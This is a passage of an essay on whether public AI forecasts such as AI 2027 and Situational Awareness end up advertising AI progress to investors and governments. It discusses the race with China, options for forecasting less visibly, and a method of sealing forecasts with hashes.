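Developers may also learn from a forecast which approach will work. From "AI will win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July" they learn only that someone thinks it possible, but a forecast that explained how could save them months. Yudkowsky praised Hassabis and Amodei for their bold predictions. Both had worked out which approach would succeed and used that knowledge to build AI companies. Well before companies sold anything similar, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay described models that run longer and check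 one another's work, though there is no sign that any company got the idea from him.

A correct forecast advertises AI better than a failed one. If a surprising event like Event B happens, the news should raise an investor's confidence in fast progress as much as any other listener's. The investor would have heard the news without the forecast, but the forecaster's success also gives her a reason to believe the next one. An advocate who builds a public record that persuades ministers will therefore persuade investors too.

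### False advertising and true advertising

When *AI 2027* came out, Marcus called such work "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic". Marcus argued that these companies need people to believe AGI is imminent so that they can raise enormous sums, and that outsiders with a gift for science fiction were distracting attention from the flaws in that story.

In his 2026 essay on the "own goal", Marcus extends the charge to governments. He thinks the advocates gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that chatbots were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that act without a human in the loop, and Hegseth got a more permissive contract from OpenAI. Marcus suspects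 hype helps explain why Hegseth was so aggressive, but he offers no evidence that Hegseth listened to any advocate.

Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who complains that advocates assumed politicians would respond sensibly to careful arguments. Mock says they spent years warning about AI escaping its makers' control but never considered what government leaders would do once told that the technology was the hinge of history. This is a fair point, and a forecaster should think about how her audience will react. But Mock also says the advocates' predictions have almost all been wrong, which doesn't fit the record on capabilities, where most forecasters expected too little progress.

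The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the promoters' claims about a technology but presents the result as terrible instead of wonderful. A reader of Marcus's essay applied the term to the advocates and added that the preposterous future problems they warn about hide the harms AI does now. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had already called some of these "wannabe Cassandras" the industry's biggest champions.

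*AI 2027* is open to the criticism that it advertises progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out on its first page that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had predicted AGI within five years. A forecaster can do better by relying on measurements the companies don't control and by saying what AI still can't do, as Cotra did when she included a wedding among her tasks for 2026.

Marcus's complaint depends on the forecasts being exaggerated, because an investor who believes an accurate forecast hasn't been fooled. A different complaint gets stronger when the forecasts are right. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that advocates inspired people to build superintelligence by persuading them that it was achievable and supremely powerful. He gives several examples:

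- Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to Yudkowsky's research institute and met the company's founder at one of its events.
- Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference about such dangers, and helped to found OpenAI months later.
- Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that worries about AI, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.
- From 2015 the effective altruism movement invited leaders of AI companies to speak and recruit at its conferences.

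Landau-Taylor says he predicted this. In 2013 he asked two leading figures, including the head of Yudkowsky's institute, why they expected a campaign about the danger to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both agreed that it might make things worse, and neither argued that the benefits would be larger. He admits he was wrong about the kind of race, because he expected rivalry with foreign projects and instead American companies competed for profit.

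This is the best evidence that warnings can backfire, but it shows more clearly that the advocates had contact with these companies than that they caused them to start sooner. Landau-Taylor doesn't estimate how much later the companies would have started without the advocates. Much of what the advocates provided was money, introductions and recruits, which can help a company much more than a published forecast. The effect has probably also shrunk, because persuading one investor matters much less now that AI is widely known than it did when hardly anyone would fund such research.

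### What the vice president took from *AI 2027*

Governments took longer to persuade than investors. JD Vance discussed *AI 2027* with Ross Douthat in Rome in May 2025, on the weekend of Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass (date from Catholic World Report, 2025). Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo and told his audience that "some kind of machine god" might arrive by 2027. Vance said he had read the paper but hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

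The pseudonymous writer SE Gyges thinks the scenario encouraged this reaction. In the story, China steals the leading American company's model and the race tightens. Chinese AI is always misaligned, with goals its developers didn't intend, and only American AI has a chance of being safe. Making AI safe and beating China therefore look like the same task. Gyges complains that the techno-thriller material about the arms race obscures the argument about safety. He also reads the scenario as a variation on OpenAI's business plan, since in one ending the president shuts down the leading company's American rivals and sells most of their computing power to it.

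A defender of the scenario replied that officials in Washington had made China their top priority for more than a decade, so getting a vice president not to dismiss a pause outright was a remarkable achievement for one piece of writing. Kokotajlo added that he had meant to portray a bumbling government captured by company lobbyists, and was sorry this hadn't come across.

The order of events supports the defender. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that companies began using the race with China to win contracts and resist regulation in 2017 and 2018. Vance's February speech in Paris against "hand-wringing about safety" also came before *AI 2027*. Brundage's *Emergency blog post* lists American leadership and opposition to overregulation among the speech's main themes. Fortune (2025) noted that more than 60 nations, including China, signed a declaration on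 responsible AI, but the United States did not.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman tells American intelligence officials that China has started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needs billions to keep up |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg warns the Senate that restrictions would leave American companies behind Chinese ones |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, takes out a full-page advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" |
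| February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* comes out |
| May 2025 | Vance says he has read it |

So *AI 2027* didn't give Vance the idea of a race, though it may have given him one more reason to fear losing. Gyges is right that the story did little to challenge that fear. The race was also one of the weaker parts of the forecast, since the Chinese push it predicted for mid-2026 hadn't happened. According to Transformer, China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. Many of the first Chinese articles and videos about *AI 2027* left out the race and discussed how AI might reach human level.

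Advocates had more influence on the previous administration. After ChatGPT came out, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever built it first dominate the world. Transformer traces these ideas partly to research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, and discloses that the same foundation, now renamed, is its own main funder. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes the strategy that follows from such beliefs as accelerating as much as possible at home while denying China chips and technology.

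The idea then spread to Congress and the military. Beall (2025) told a House hearing in June 2025 that America was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial dominance and an unprecedented one to superintelligence. In January 2026, Hegseth signed an "AI Acceleration Strategy" declaring that the risks of moving too slowly now outweighed those of moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief points out that the budget didn't match the strategy, and the government was trimming some of the agencies needed to carry it out.

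Landau-Taylor predicted that a government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for military purposes instead of regulating it. Hegseth's strategy fits that prediction, but a few months later officials were discussing safety reviews of new models. Since Landau-Taylor gave no date or threshold, both he and his critics can claim to have been right.

### Following the money

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the clearest case of a forecast that attracted money. Soon after publishing it, he started a hedge fund of the same name, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

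Investors evidently believed him, but we can't tell from that how much faster AI is moving as a result. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If they spend $300 billion a year, $1.5 billion would cover less than two days. And when a fund buys existing shares, its money goes to the previous owners, not the company, although a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise more. Besides warning people, Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, so he wanted more investment.

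The fund also affects how much listeners should trust his later forecasts. He loses money if he is wrong, as with a bet, but he can also profit just by convincing other people, because their buying raises prices long before anyone finds out whether AGI is coming.

METR's chart of time horizons could influence investors too, since it reduces AI progress to a single rising line that suggests next year's products will do far more. Nobody seems to have measured whether the chart affects investors. Researchers could look at share prices in the days after METR publishes a figure, as Barnett and King did after chemical accidents, but METR often publishes after a model's release, when investors have already reacted to the model itself. The chart may also look more exact than it is. One reader of Marcus's essay on the scenario's postponement found it laughable that anyone could accurately measure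 how long a programming task takes.

For most investors, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic should be more persuasive than a chart or a scenario, and no advocate had to advertise it. But some investors put money into a company before it has any revenue. In the spring of 2025, Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion and had never made a product. The AI Futures Project used this example to argue that private demonstrations would be enough to sustain investment during an intelligence explosion. Investors in such a company rely on the founders' reputation and on their own beliefs about superintelligence, and a persuasive forecast could affect those beliefs.

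### What silence would cost

AI companies would keep advertising progress even if advocates stopped forecasting it. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's AI policy, and in August 2025 one of its founders and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. But a warning from someone with nothing to sell may be more convincing than an advertisement, so advocates' forecasts may still add to the publicity, even though the companies produce more of it.

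A better reply is that governments can't prepare for something nobody has described. A forecast can also lead people to demand restraint. In late 2026 Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people might lose control of it. Less than two years earlier, he had told Trump to win the AI war. A congresswoman responded to Wang's warning by calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. *AI 2027* also returned to the news in September 2026 because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic in protest, according to Perfil's *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate*.

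The AI Futures Project considers the reception of *AI 2027* mostly good. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched one of the interviews. The group gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that some people who disagreed with the scenario still found it worth reading. He was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios. He thinks that people who come to AI safety through *AI 2027* probably have a clearer picture of the danger than they would have got elsewhere. The group gives no figure for readers who went to work on making AI more powerful, and would have trouble finding one.

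The reaction of governments matters most, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecast attracts extra investment that brings dangerous AI forward by two days, and has a 30% chance of making a government start preparing 30 days sooner. On average, it adds 0.3 × 30 − 2 = 7 days of preparation. If there is also a chance *q* that the forecast leads some government to race, bringing the danger forward by another 180 days, the forecast still helps on average only if *q* is below 7/180, or about 4%.

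Defence officials may be the readers most likely to race, and these forecasts now reach them directly. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) told readers of the military news site Defense One that superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. An advocate who expects such readers should say what she wants them to do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) deliberately didn't. It said that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal was predictive accuracy, which left Vance to supply a recommendation of his own. In three public lectures, Christiano (2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) both predicted much faster progress within a year or two and argued that the world should probably slow down now. Listeners may suspect that such a forecast has been bent to support the recommendation, but they are less likely to mistake it for an argument for going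 faster.

### Ways to advertise less

An advocate can keep a record of forecasts in ways that give less help to the people she worries about, but each of those ways makes the record less convincing.

| Option | Who learns less from it | Cost in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast incidents and safety failures | Investors | Few events to score, and more disputes about what happened |
| Forecast or recommend policy | Investors and developers | Little evidence that she understands AI |
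| Leave out the technical route | Developers | Readers can't check her reasoning |
| Brief officials privately | Investors, recruits and developers | No public record |
| Seal the forecast until a set date | Everyone, until she opens it | No warning in the meantime, and nobody to challenge the wording |

Forecasts of incidents can still advertise power. "An AI agent will break into a bank this year" would alarm a regulator, but it would also suggest to a general that AI agents are useful weapons. Forecasts of incidents also need dates. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security firm Gladstone AI, expect a disaster bad enough to make Trump and Xi negotiate. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris described a scenario in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. This is clearly not marketing,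 but nobody can score it as a forecast unless he adds a deadline and a probability.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues have moved towards policy since writing *AI 2027*. Their *AI 2040* (2026) describes a world where the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, which they recommend but don't predict. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026), even if the audience probably won't listen. Critics can't fault the plan for failing to come true, but the team will also gain little credit as forecasters from it. A group can avoid capability forecasts without keeping technical secrets. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants all AI research made public so that dozens of companies can catch up, which would be reckless without the international deal the plan also includes.

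Leaving out the technical route weakens a forecast the least. An advocate can predict that AI will do a certain job by December without saying how, and graders can still judge whether the forecast came true. Readers will find it harder to tell whether she understood the subject or guessed, but they can judge that from a long enough record. She has no reason to leave out ideas that every developer already knows.

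Private briefings reach officials without giving investors anything to quote. The Harris brothers built relationships with senior officials despite having no background in national security, and they published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. When Shapira asked about preparing to bomb data centres that go rogue, Jeremie Harris answered, "Certain things don't have to be said." An official who has heard someone's forecasts for years may know that person's record better than any outsider. But a new minister can't check what an adviser told her predecessor, and the adviser may remember only the successes. Altman privately warned intelligence officials in 2017 about China's "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them concluded that the project was just a sales pitch.

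### How to seal a forecast

Sealing lets a forecaster keep a prediction secret and later prove that she made it on a certain day. She needs a *hash function*, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. Changing even a comma in the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its string or to find a second text that gives the same string.

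1. She writes out the forecast in full, with its criteria, date and probability.
2. She adds about 30 random letters and digits at the end and saves several copies of the file.
3. She runs the whole text through the hash function.
4. She publishes the resulting string, along with the day on which she will open the forecast, somewhere she can't alter it afterwards.
5. On that day she publishes the text and the random characters. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with the string she published.

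Without the random characters, a rival might guess the forecast. If he suspected it was about the Mathematical Olympiad, he could write 1,000 likely versions and combine each with every whole-number probability from 0% to 100%. A laptop could test the resulting 101,000 texts in seconds. Thirty random characters add more possibilities than any computer could try.

Sealing makes it easy to cheat by revealing only the predictions that come true. A forecaster could seal ten predictions, each claiming with certainty that a milestone will arrive in a different year from 2027 to 2036. If it arrives in 2031, she can open that year's prediction, say nothing about the other nine and appear to have known the date.

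A numbered list prevents this. On the page with her other forecasts, she might write:

> These are my sealed forecasts 1 to 10. I have no others. I will open all of them on 31 January 2037. Any that I don't open will count as wrong, with a squared penalty of 1.

If she opened all ten forecasts, her trick would earn nine penalties of 1 and one of 0, for a Brier score of 0.9. Someone who honestly gave each year a 10% chance would score 0.09. She could also put all ten forecasts in one file and publish a single hash, so she couldn't open one without the rest. Neither method stops her from hiding a second list under another name, so readers should ignore any sealed forecast that she didn't announce on her main page when she made it.

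Even an honest sealed forecast can't warn anyone while it is closed. Opponents can't point out a loophole in the wording, and they can't put their own probabilities on record, so nobody will know later how surprising the forecaster's success was. She can partly solve these problems by showing the text to one sceptic who promises to keep it secret, and asking him to seal his own probability for the same event. They would then open both on the same day.

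Sealing a forecast makes the most sense when publishing it would reveal an idea that developers may not have had. Sealing is pointless for forecasts of revenue or test scores, because companies advertise those figures anyway.

The forecaster should also plan for a crisis that comes before the opening date, when a closed list is no use to the minister. The published rules can let her open the list early, as long as she opens all of it. The minister's staff could then check the hashes that afternoon and see what she got wrong as well as right.
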